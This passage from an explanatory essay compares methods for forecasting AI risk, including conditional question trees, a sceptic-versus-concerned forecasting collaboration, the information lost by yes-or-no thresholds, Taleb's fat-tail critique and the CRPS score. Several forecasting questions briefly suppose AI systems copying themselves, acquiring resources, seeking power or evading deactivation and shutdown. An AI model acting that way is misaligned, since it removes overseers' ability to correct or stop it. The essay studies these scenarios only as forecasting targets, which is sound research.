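Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, those from the interviews were on average eleven times as informative, but there were too few answers for the difference to be statistically significant (p = .10).

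The table shows some of the results as average percentages of the maximum. Several of the questions concern alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
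| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment but poor prospects for safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Human–machine intelligence parity (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
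| AI handles company purchasing | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated scored higher than all ten popular ones. Popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%. People on forecasting sites often choose topics they find interesting in themselves, so a low score doesn't make a question bad. But a government that wanted early warning of extinction risk would learn little by following the most popular questions. Harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the full interview set and 7% in a larger collection of platform questions.

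The factor of nine probably overstates the advantage of interviewing experts. The researchers chose most of the interview questions for the final survey partly because they had scored well in the quick round, often with the same eight superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. Some of the difference may therefore come from the screening, which a forecasting site could also do. One hint of this is that the superforecasters found the purchasing question, which the researchers had picked at random from the lower half of the interview set, less informative than most of the popular questions. The screening was far from perfect, though, since the question about a million deaths failed the quick round and later ranked first.

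A few unusual answers also had a large effect on the averages. Without the superforecaster whose forecast would go from 0.1% to 10%, the average for administrative disempowerment would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. That would lower the average for the 2030 interview questions by about a third, but they would still score well above the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real minority view. They found no significant differences between individual interview questions, so the order of questions in the table is much less reliable than the overall comparison.

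The low probabilities make the method harder to use, because few people have practice in telling 0.1% from 0.3%. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, against 16.8% for the experts. The method also takes a lot of effort. Experts were happy to give an hour's interview but much less keen to rate the questions afterwards, so only four to six answered each one. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

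### What two opposing camps learned about their disagreement

The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. In April and May 2023 the two groups argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

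The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy responses to AI as the reason, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could describe the other's main arguments well.

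The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", near-term events that might explain the disagreement. They turned 33 into quick forecasting questions and studied a few in more depth. The table gives the median answers to six of them, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if yes | Chance of catastrophe if no |
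|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
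| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 23.8% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

The METR question reduced the groups' expected disagreement the most. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this with "value of discrimination", which compares how much two people disagree now with how much they expect to disagree once they know the answer. The median pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points and expected the gap to narrow to 21.48, so the question accounted for about 5% of their disagreement.

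The same study gives an invented example of a much better crux. Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction would be about 90% likely if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether it happened would resolve almost all of their disagreement about extinction.

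The real participants disagreed about both how likely the events were and what they would mean. Whatever METR finds, the median concerned participant will put the risk above 20% and the median sceptic will put it at 1% or less. A theoretical solution to alignment would close nearly all of the gap, lowering the concerned group's estimate to 2% and leaving the sceptics' unchanged, but both groups gave it only a 5% chance.

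Logic also limits how far a near-term question can move someone who is already confident. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both studies, adds in its project summary that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

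A question can also be good for comparing forecasters but useless for understanding the risk. The concerned group gave the US testing requirement an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, so a yes would favour the concerned group's forecasts by 8 to 1 and a no would favour the sceptics' by 4.5 to 1. Yet neither answer would change the median participant's view of catastrophe. The median participant in each group would also learn nothing about the risk from knowing whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw little connection between growth and AI risk, and some noted that the US economy had grown that fast before AI.

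Poor wording may have hidden other cruxes. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, since this could put them in conflict with people. But a question that required four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this behaviour had no value for the median participant in either group. One concerned participant wouldn't have updated much because such demonstrations seemed easy to produce.

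Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants trust their peers to respond to new evidence, rather than because they want to conform. That is reasonable, but it makes the question less useful as a warning sign, because a policymaker would know to watch the experts but not which developments the experts should be watching.

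The longer-term forecasts showed that much of the dispute was about speed, which a single question about catastrophe by 2100 would not reveal. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But their median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450, respectively. They gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing.

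The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In the comments under the institute's summary, one reader argued that this difference might come from the positions themselves, since anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that the concerned group's argument is wrong too. The project cannot show which reader is right, but it did rule out some simpler explanations for the disagreement, such as the two sides never having listened to each other's arguments.

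### Committing in advance

People often reinterpret their beliefs after a surprise. Writing down P(U|c) beforehand makes this harder. The median sceptic, for example, would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if METR reported the dangerous abilities. If METR does report them and the sceptics don't raise their estimates, anyone will be able to see that they did not do what they predicted.

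The value of such commitments depends on how carefully forecasters think them through. In a ten-minute exercise, participants considered "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills people in two separate events with a growing death toll. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on a more carefully specified version, the median answer was 17%, lower than the median if the events did not happen. Both the wording and the time allowed changed, so it is hard to say which mattered more. But the same disaster can suggest both that AI is more dangerous and that governments will take the danger more seriously, and people may not think of both at once.

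Will Aldred raised this problem in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study. The experts in the study seemed to think extinction was more than twice as likely after administrative disempowerment as without it, even though such a warning might prompt people to act. The institute replied that the sample was very small, and that the experts may have expected frozen bank accounts and lost votes to provoke a weaker response than deaths would.

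A conditional forecast also doesn't show whether the event causes the change. A forecaster who thinks strict AI laws would reduce the risk might still be more worried if the US passed them, because she thinks politicians would do so only if AI had already become frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants answered in this way, taking the event as a sign of what else had happened. Readers who want to know whether a policy would help therefore need a different question, about its effect with everything else held constant.

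Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same wording. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture an AI that resists a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while someone who doesn't may picture a trivial incident that technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts will differ partly because they are thinking about different cases, which is another reason to spend time on the definition.

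### What a gold medal can settle

Forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, can already be checked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal there in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters predicted and five years earlier than the experts did.

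These figures are not enough to calculate how much credit each group deserves, because a median date doesn't show how likely a forecaster thought an earlier success was. Suppose one forecaster had given gold by 2025 a 10% chance and another had given it 20%. The gold result would double the odds that the second had the better picture of AI progress, so an observer who had trusted them equally would now put the chance of that at two-thirds. If no system had won gold, the odds would have moved only from even to 9 to 8 in favour of the first. One surprising result is useful evidence, but the less accurate forecaster could easily have been unlucky.

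Correctly forecasting AI's progress in mathematics is even weaker evidence of being right about extinction risk. Rosenberg and colleagues cite the Olympiad dates as an example of experts and superforecasters having fairly similar short-term expectations but disagreeing greatly about long-term risk. In their own project, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. Learning the answer had no value for the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe, and only 0.29% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant's.

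### Does splitting a question make the forecast more accurate?

Value of information measures how much forecasters expect to learn, which can be a lot even when their beliefs are badly wrong. Neither study therefore shows that splitting up the extinction question improved the estimate of extinction.

Splitting a question exposes some mistakes. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 0.1% chance, a nearer event 5%, and extinction following that event 3%. The last two numbers imply a 0.15% chance that both happen, which is more than the total she gave extinction. If she had given only the 0.1%, she might not have noticed the conflict. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first, and their survey prompted people to revise them. Revising makes a forecaster's answers consistent, although she could still change the wrong number.

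Working through yes-or-no hypotheses may also change a forecaster's overall estimate. Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of answers to four questions. Two of them raised their estimated probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five did not change theirs. The increases could be due to events in the months since the main survey or to thinking through more ways for things to go wrong. If the exercise was responsible, nobody yet knows whether it corrected an oversight or made vivid scenarios seem too likely.

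There is little evidence about long-range forecasts of any kind. Most research on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years, and the average question in the Good Judgment Project's best-known comparison of superforecasters with other participants was open for 214 days. Experts have beaten simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but they were much less accurate over 25 years than over two. McCaslin and colleagues point out that researchers don't know how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, or how best to ask for them.

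They suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether people update as they predicted. They have also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the answers arrive much sooner. The same eight superforecasters took part in both AI studies, and the expert groups overlapped substantially, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. Even if one group's forecasts for 2030 prove clearly better, we still won't know how much to trust that group about 2100, since predicting AI's abilities a few years ahead and judging whether it will destroy humanity may require different skills.

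## How much does a single threshold and date leave out?

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters both give an AI milestone a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2040. They agree exactly on a yes-or-no question with that cut-off date, but they may disagree about almost everything else.

The first forecaster gives the milestone the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't already arrived. If that yearly chance is h, the chance of going 14 years without the milestone is (1 − h)¹⁴. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives a yearly chance of about 4.8%. Four years will have passed by the end of 2030, so her probability for that date is 1 − 0.5^(4/14), or 18%. For the end of 2060 it is 1 − 0.5^(34/14), or 81%.

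The second forecaster's probabilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the end of 2040, with a standard deviation of four years. The end of 2030 is 2.5 standard deviations before the centre, so he gives the milestone only a 0.6% chance of arriving by then. The end of 2060 is five standard deviations after the centre, so he is nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived by that date.

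| By the end of | Constant yearly chance | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 2035 | 36% | 11% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 61% | 89% |
| 2060 | 81% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a regulator needs four years to train inspectors. If she trusts the first forecaster, she should start immediately, because there is almost a one-in-five chance that the milestone will arrive before the inspectors are ready. If she trusts the second, she can wait until the end of 2030 and still face only a 7% chance of being late. A government planning for 2060 can ignore the possibility that the milestone still hasn't happened if it trusts the second forecaster, but needs a plan for it if it trusts the first, who gives it a 19% chance.

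The two forecasters would also react differently to the same news. If 2040 ended without the milestone, the first would move her median to 2054, because her yearly chance would stay the same. The second would move his by less than three years, to the autumn of 2043.

Both forecasters will get a Brier score of 0.25 on the 2040 question whether the answer is yes or no, so it can never show which of them had the better overall view. A question with a cut-off at the end of 2030 could separate them. A yes would be strong evidence, favouring the first forecaster by about 29 to 1, but a no would favour the second by only 1.2 to 1.

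### What a yes-or-no result throws away

A yes-or-no answer carries, on average, at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. It carries less when one answer is more likely. If a yes has a 10% chance, the answer carries about 0.47 bits, and if a yes has a 1% chance, about 0.08 bits. Learning the year of an event that is equally likely to happen in any of 32 years gives five bits.

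A yes-or-no hypothesis can stop providing information well before its deadline, as forecasts of METR's time horizons show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A hypothesis with a threshold of three hours would have resolved yes that day, and its answer would have been the same whether the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 3.5 hours or 12.

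Statisticians have worked out how much precision a researcher loses by recording many measurements only as yes or no. Suppose she draws n values from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ and averages them to estimate its centre. Her estimate has a variance of σ²/n. Now suppose she records only whether each value is above a threshold, which happens to be exactly at the median, and estimates the centre from the share of yeses. That share has a variance of 1/(4n), and it changes at a rate of 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit as the centre moves. Dividing the variance by the square of that rate gives the variance of her new estimate, (π/2)σ²/n.

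Her estimate therefore has π/2 times the variance it had before, so she keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64%. She needs 157 yes-or-no records to do as well as 100 measurements. This is the best case, with the threshold at the median. She keeps 44% of the information if the threshold is one standard deviation away, and only 13% if it is two. Questions about unlikely outcomes, which are common in AI forecasting, have thresholds far from the median.

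Psychologists and medical researchers have long warned against splitting a continuous measure into two categories, which they call dichotomising. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, found that splitting one of two normally distributed variables at its mean reduced the power to detect a correlation between them by as much as discarding 38% of the cases. Splitting both was like discarding 60%. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, equated a median split with discarding a third of the data. In their example from primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, a model that used patients' exact levels of the pigment bilirubin explained 31% more of the variation in the data than one that split the levels at the median.

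Altman and Royston also object that a cut-off makes people just either side of it look very different when they are nearly the same. The hypothesis that the US employment ratio will fall below 50% has this problem. Ratios of 49.9% and 30% both count as a yes, while 50.1% counts as a no.

Researchers still commonly reduce numerical outcomes to yes or no. In *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, the statistician Erik van Zwet (2026) describes his study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised medical trials. Two-thirds of the trials had yes-or-no outcomes. These trials had more participants on average than those with numerical outcomes, yet their standard errors were larger and fewer of their results were statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dichotomising, because some outcomes, such as death, are yes-or-no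 by nature, and the trials tested different treatments. But the results fit the theory, and researchers who chose to reduce a number to a yes or no could have avoided the loss of information.

The 64% figure depends on the data being normal, or on some transformation making them so, and on the spread staying the same. Mathias, a reader of van Zwet's post, showed why the second condition matters. If two groups both average zero but have standard deviations of 1 and 2, about 31% of the first group will be below −0.5, against 40% of the second, so a yes-or-no comparison will find a difference even though the averages are identical. Similarly, if AI companies became more unequal without improving on average, more of them would pass a high threshold, and an observer who saw only how many passed might conclude that the whole industry had improved.

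Doctors sometimes defend yes-or-no data by saying that they must eventually decide whether to treat someone. Another reader answered that a track coach also has to decide who makes the team, but she doesn't replace her stopwatch with one that shows only "fast" and "slow". Van Zwet agrees that a yes-or-no outcome sometimes makes sense. It does if it doesn't matter how far past the threshold the result is.

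These findings are about many measurements, while most AI milestones happen once, so they apply most directly when someone looks back over many questions to judge whether AI is advancing faster than people expected. A hundred benchmark scores would answer that better than a hundred records of whether AI passed each threshold. A forecasting site that asks yes-or-no questions can still store the final score or the event's date with each answer.

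### The chance of a disaster and the size of one

A threshold also leaves out how far past it an outcome might go. This is the main complaint of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events. A trader in one of his books predicts that the market will go up but bets on it going down, because he thinks a fall, though less likely, could be enormous.

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, expresses the problem with two integrals. Let X be the size of an outcome, f(x) its probability density, K a threshold and g(x) the harm or benefit from an outcome of size x. Then:

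I₁ = ∫_K^∞ g(x) f(x) dx

I₂ = g(K) × ∫_K^∞ f(x) dx

The first integral, I₁, is the expected impact of everything above the threshold. The second, I₂, is the probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the impact exactly at it. The two are equal only if every outcome above K has the same impact, as in a bet that pays a fixed sum. Budgeting $100 million for a "10% chance of a loss of at least $1 billion" treats I₂ as if it were I₁.

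How wrong this is depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probabilities fall as outcomes get larger. In a power-law tail, the chance of exceeding x is Lx^(−α), where L is a constant and α, the tail index, is lower when extreme outcomes are more likely. The density is then αLx^(−α−1). If impact is simply proportional to size, so that g(x) = x, the integrals for any α above 1 are:

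I₁ = ∫_K^∞ αLx^(−α) dx = αLK^(1−α) / (α − 1)

I₂ = K × LK^(−α) = LK^(1−α)

Dividing the first by the second gives α/(α − 1). The ratio is 1.5 when α is 3, and 3 when α is 1.5. It is more than 7 when α is 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth.

Two insurers might both see a 10% chance that AI-assisted hacking will cost their clients at least $1 billion next year, but one thinks α is 3 and the other thinks it is 1.5. If losses cross the threshold, the first expects them to average $1.5 billion, with a 0.1% chance of exceeding $10 billion. The second expects an average of $3 billion and a 3.2% chance of exceeding $10 billion. They would give the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but the second should charge twice as much to cover such losses in full.

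Thin-tailed quantities are much safer to treat this way. For a normal distribution, Taleb calculates a ratio of about 1.4 at a threshold exceeded 10% of the time and 1.08 at one exceeded 0.1% of the time, so the shortcut gets more accurate as the event gets rarer. With a power law, raising the threshold doesn't improve the ratio.

The probability and the expected impact can even move in opposite directions. Taleb's example uses a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail. Suppose a venture has an average payoff of $1 million. When its uncertainty parameter is 0.5, it has a 40% chance of beating that average, and payoffs above the average contribute about $600,000 of the expected million. If the parameter rises to 2 and the average stays the same, the chance falls to 16%, but the contribution rises to about $840,000. A forecaster who tracked only the probability would think the upside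 had shrunk.

Taleb also describes how Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a property "collapse" in 2007. The bank's position made money in a mild decline but lost heavily in a severe one, so it lost $10 billion even though it was right about the crisis.

### What Taleb and Tetlock still disagree about

Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments popularised yes-or-no forecasting, accepted much of this early on. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) agree that real-world stakes usually vary in size and that yes-or-no forecasts capture them poorly. They later quarrelled over the implications. In a 2022 article, Taleb and two co-authors accused the superforecasting programme of pretending to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments.

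Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that this was never the aim. The US intelligence agencies wanted better probabilities for events in the near future, so the organisers chose questions they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

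They see the two approaches as complementary. Better forecasting improves the trade-off between missed events and false alarms, and how cautious a government wants to be determines where on that trade-off it should operate. In their illustration, a government that wants warning of half of all real threats would get false alarms in about 16% of harmless cases if it relied on superforecasters, and 31% if it relied on ordinary forecasters. A more cautious government that wants to catch 84% of real threats would get false alarms in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters.

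Tetlock and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. A government can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, so it must decide that some are too unlikely to prepare for. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny that the approaches are complementary. They write the expected impact above a threshold, here called G, in a different form:

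G = K × P(X > K) + ∫_K^∞ P(X > x) dx

A yes-or-no forecast can supply only the first term. For the second insurer, that term is $100 million and the other is $200 million. They conclude that skill at predicting the probability provides no information about G when the tail is fat. They also show that a small error in the probability can produce a huge error in the size of the loss. Halving the probability from 1% to 0.5% raises the corresponding loss by about a quarter if α is 3, but quadruples it if α is 0.5.

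According to Taleb and colleagues, the tail index (α) is well below 1 for pandemics and wars, which would make the expected impact infinite if deaths had no upper limit. The world's population sets a limit, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the worst possible case. With α at 0.5, a threshold of one million deaths and a ceiling of eight billion, the average death toll for events above the threshold is about 89 million. The probability that a war will kill at least a million people is therefore a poor guide to how many deaths to expect.

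Both sides now accept that the probability of crossing a threshold doesn't measure the size of the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues say that assessing extreme risks would require asking forecasters for full probability distributions and using different scoring rules. They also acknowledge that the tournaments covered events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely.

But the probability does give some information about G, although Taleb and colleagues say it gives *none*. For a power law with a fixed α, expected harm is the probability multiplied by K × α/(α − 1), so a tenfold rise in the probability means a tenfold rise in expected harm. Their claim is fairer when α is unknown. If α could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3, the multiplier α/(α − 1) ranges from 11 down to 1.5, and that uncertainty is almost as large as the president's jump from 1% to 10%. A good forecaster of pandemics would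 have to estimate both the probability and α. Taleb and colleagues also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any real decision. It probably wouldn't change many, but that is an objection to false precision rather than to probabilities.

Nobody knows whether superforecasters' skill extends to rare events. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but say that neither side of the debate knows how quickly. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes Taleb and Tetlock's joint view that nobody has worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that few people would live long enough to see the results. Skill at long-range forecasting also seems to vary by subject. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), experts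 on nuclear proliferation did better than non-experts at every trade-off between hits and false alarms, but experts on border changes did not.

### Whether it will happen, and when

A single date also mixes how likely an event is to happen at all with how soon it will come if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about these separately in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with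 a median year of 2047.

A single forecaster with these beliefs would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would be a misleading summary. Her overall probability reaches 50% when her conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% she gives for 2050 and the 75% she gives for 2065, so linear interpolation gives an overall median of 2057 or 2058.

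The gap grows quickly as the first probability falls. If she gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100, her overall median would be the date when the conditional curve reaches 83%, some time after 2065. If she gave it less than 50%, she would have no overall median this century, though her conditional median could still be 2050.

This arithmetic works for one person, but it may not work for a panel. Consider three invented panellists:

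| | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Overall median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2040 | early 2040s |
| Ben | 80% | 2090 | 2090s |
| Chloe | 40% | 2050 | none before 2100 |

The panel's median probability is 80% and its median conditional year is 2050, the same as in the real survey, but the median of the three overall dates is Ben's, in the 2090s. The 80% and the 2050 came from different panellists. Finding the real panel's overall median would require each expert's individual answers.

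Other forecasts give a date without estimating whether the event will happen at all. Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for artificial superintelligence (an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task), with a "median of medians" of 2039. The forecast assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or AI companies, so someone who accepts Sentinel's date but thinks a catastrophe or slowdown might come first should put the probability of superintelligence by 2039 below 50%.

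### Asking at several dates

Questions about 2030 and 2060 would have revealed the disagreement between the two forecasters who agreed about 2040. Each extra date adds a point to the cumulative distribution, and a set of such questions forms a ladder. A ladder can also keep the date fixed and vary the value, for example by asking for the chance that losses next year will exceed $1 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion.

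A forecaster can instead start from fixed probabilities and give a date for each, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's years for 25%, 50% and 75%. One person's combined answers give four points: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A shared format also makes separate forecasts easier to compare. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* collects published predictions, but guesses at the forecasters' 80% intervals because they used such different kinds of ranges.

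Best guesses for several dates show the expected path of progress, but not how uncertain forecasters are about each guess. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and later rise to 33%.

Ladders also partly answer Taleb's objection, because the second term in the formula for G adds up the probabilities of crossing every higher threshold. Taleb is right that an exact match would take an infinite number of bets, but how far a finite ladder falls short depends on the tail. A finely spaced ladder that stops at $10 billion leaves out 0.3% of the expected loss above $1 billion for the insurer who thinks α is 3, and 21% for the one who thinks it is 1.5.

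The simplest way to score a ladder is to add up the Brier scores for its questions. Statisticians call the total a ranked probability score. With infinitely many thresholds the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which statisticians often credit to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be at or below x, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 for those below it. As *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question at threshold x. Lower scores are better, and they are in the same units as the outcome, so a forecast of a date gets a score in years. A forecaster who is certain of a single date scores the number of years by which she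 is wrong.

The table shows the two forecasters' scores under both methods. The three-date score uses only their probabilities that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, 2040 and 2060. If it arrives at the end of 2035, for example, the correct answers are no, yes and yes, and the first forecaster scores 0.180² + (1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.814)² = 0.317.

| Milestone arrives at the end of | Three-date score: constant chance | Three-date score: bell curve | CRPS: constant chance | CRPS: bell curve |
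|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.957 | 1.238 | 7.5 years | 8.8 years |
| 2035 | 0.317 | 0.250 | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 2050 | 0.317 | 0.250 | 6.0 years | 7.8 years |
| 2065 | 0.945 | 1.250 | 14.6 years | 22.7 years |

On both scores, the confident bell curve does better if the milestone comes in 2035 and worse if it comes very early or very late. If it comes in 2050, the two scores rank the forecasters differently. On the three-date score, 2041 and 2059 count the same, so the second forecaster looks nearly right. The CRPS penalises him for every year in which he was almost sure that the milestone had already happened, so the first forecaster comes out ahead. Adding 2045 as a fourth date would also put her ahead, with a score of 0.69 to his 1.05.

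These methods take forecasters time. Asking about four dates for each of ten topics requires forty probabilities, and the experts in the conditional trees study were reluctant to rate even a handful of questions. The answers must also be consistent, so a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance by 2040 can't give it a 25% chance by 2050. The choice of dates may itself influence the answers. The CRPS is also harder to explain than a single Brier score, and *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) says that the difficulty of calculating the CRPS has restricted its use.

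Neither score deals well with extreme risks. Like the Brier score, the CRPS rewards honest forecasts, but this is guaranteed only for distributions with a finite average. A power law with a tail index below 1 has no finite average, so a forecaster of war deaths would need to assume a ceiling or work with the logarithm of the death toll. Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 1.00, although the second forecaster thought the event was a hundred times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such cases, which would give penalties of 4.6 and 9.2 with natural logarithms.

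Using a few thresholds recovers most of the information that a single threshold loses. For normally distributed data, one threshold at the median keeps 64% of the information about the centre, two that divide the outcomes into equal thirds keep 79%, three at the quartiles keep 86%, and four that make equal fifths keep 90%. Altman and Royston likewise say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. But the forecaster has to guess in advance where to put the thresholds, and a set that covers only 2030 to 2040 would reveal little about someone who expects the milestone in 2070.

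## Do people's answers change with the way the bins are drawn?

Asking forecasters about a set of dates or categories records more of what they believe than asking about a single threshold, but the choice of categories, or bins, can change their answers. Psychologists have measured this effect with questions unrelated to AI. In surveys of AI researchers, answers to questions that look almost the same have differed by decades.

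### Named parts and equal shares

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported an experiment about causes of death in the United States. One group of people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged parts of that category separately, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These three estimates add up to 73%, though together they cover the same deaths as the single estimate of 58%.

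Tversky and Koehler explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Naming heart disease and cancer reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook. People would therefore probably give higher estimates of the chance that AI will cause a disaster by 2040 if the question listed cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and failures of the power grid. Listing ways a disaster might be prevented should lower the estimates.

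In 2005 Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a related effect that depends on the number of bins. When people divide 100% among several outcomes, they seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen found this bias toward equal shares in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

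A simple formula describes the pull. If a forecaster believes an outcome has probability p, there are N bins, and she gives equal shares a weight of w, then:

answer = w × (1/N) + (1 − w) × p

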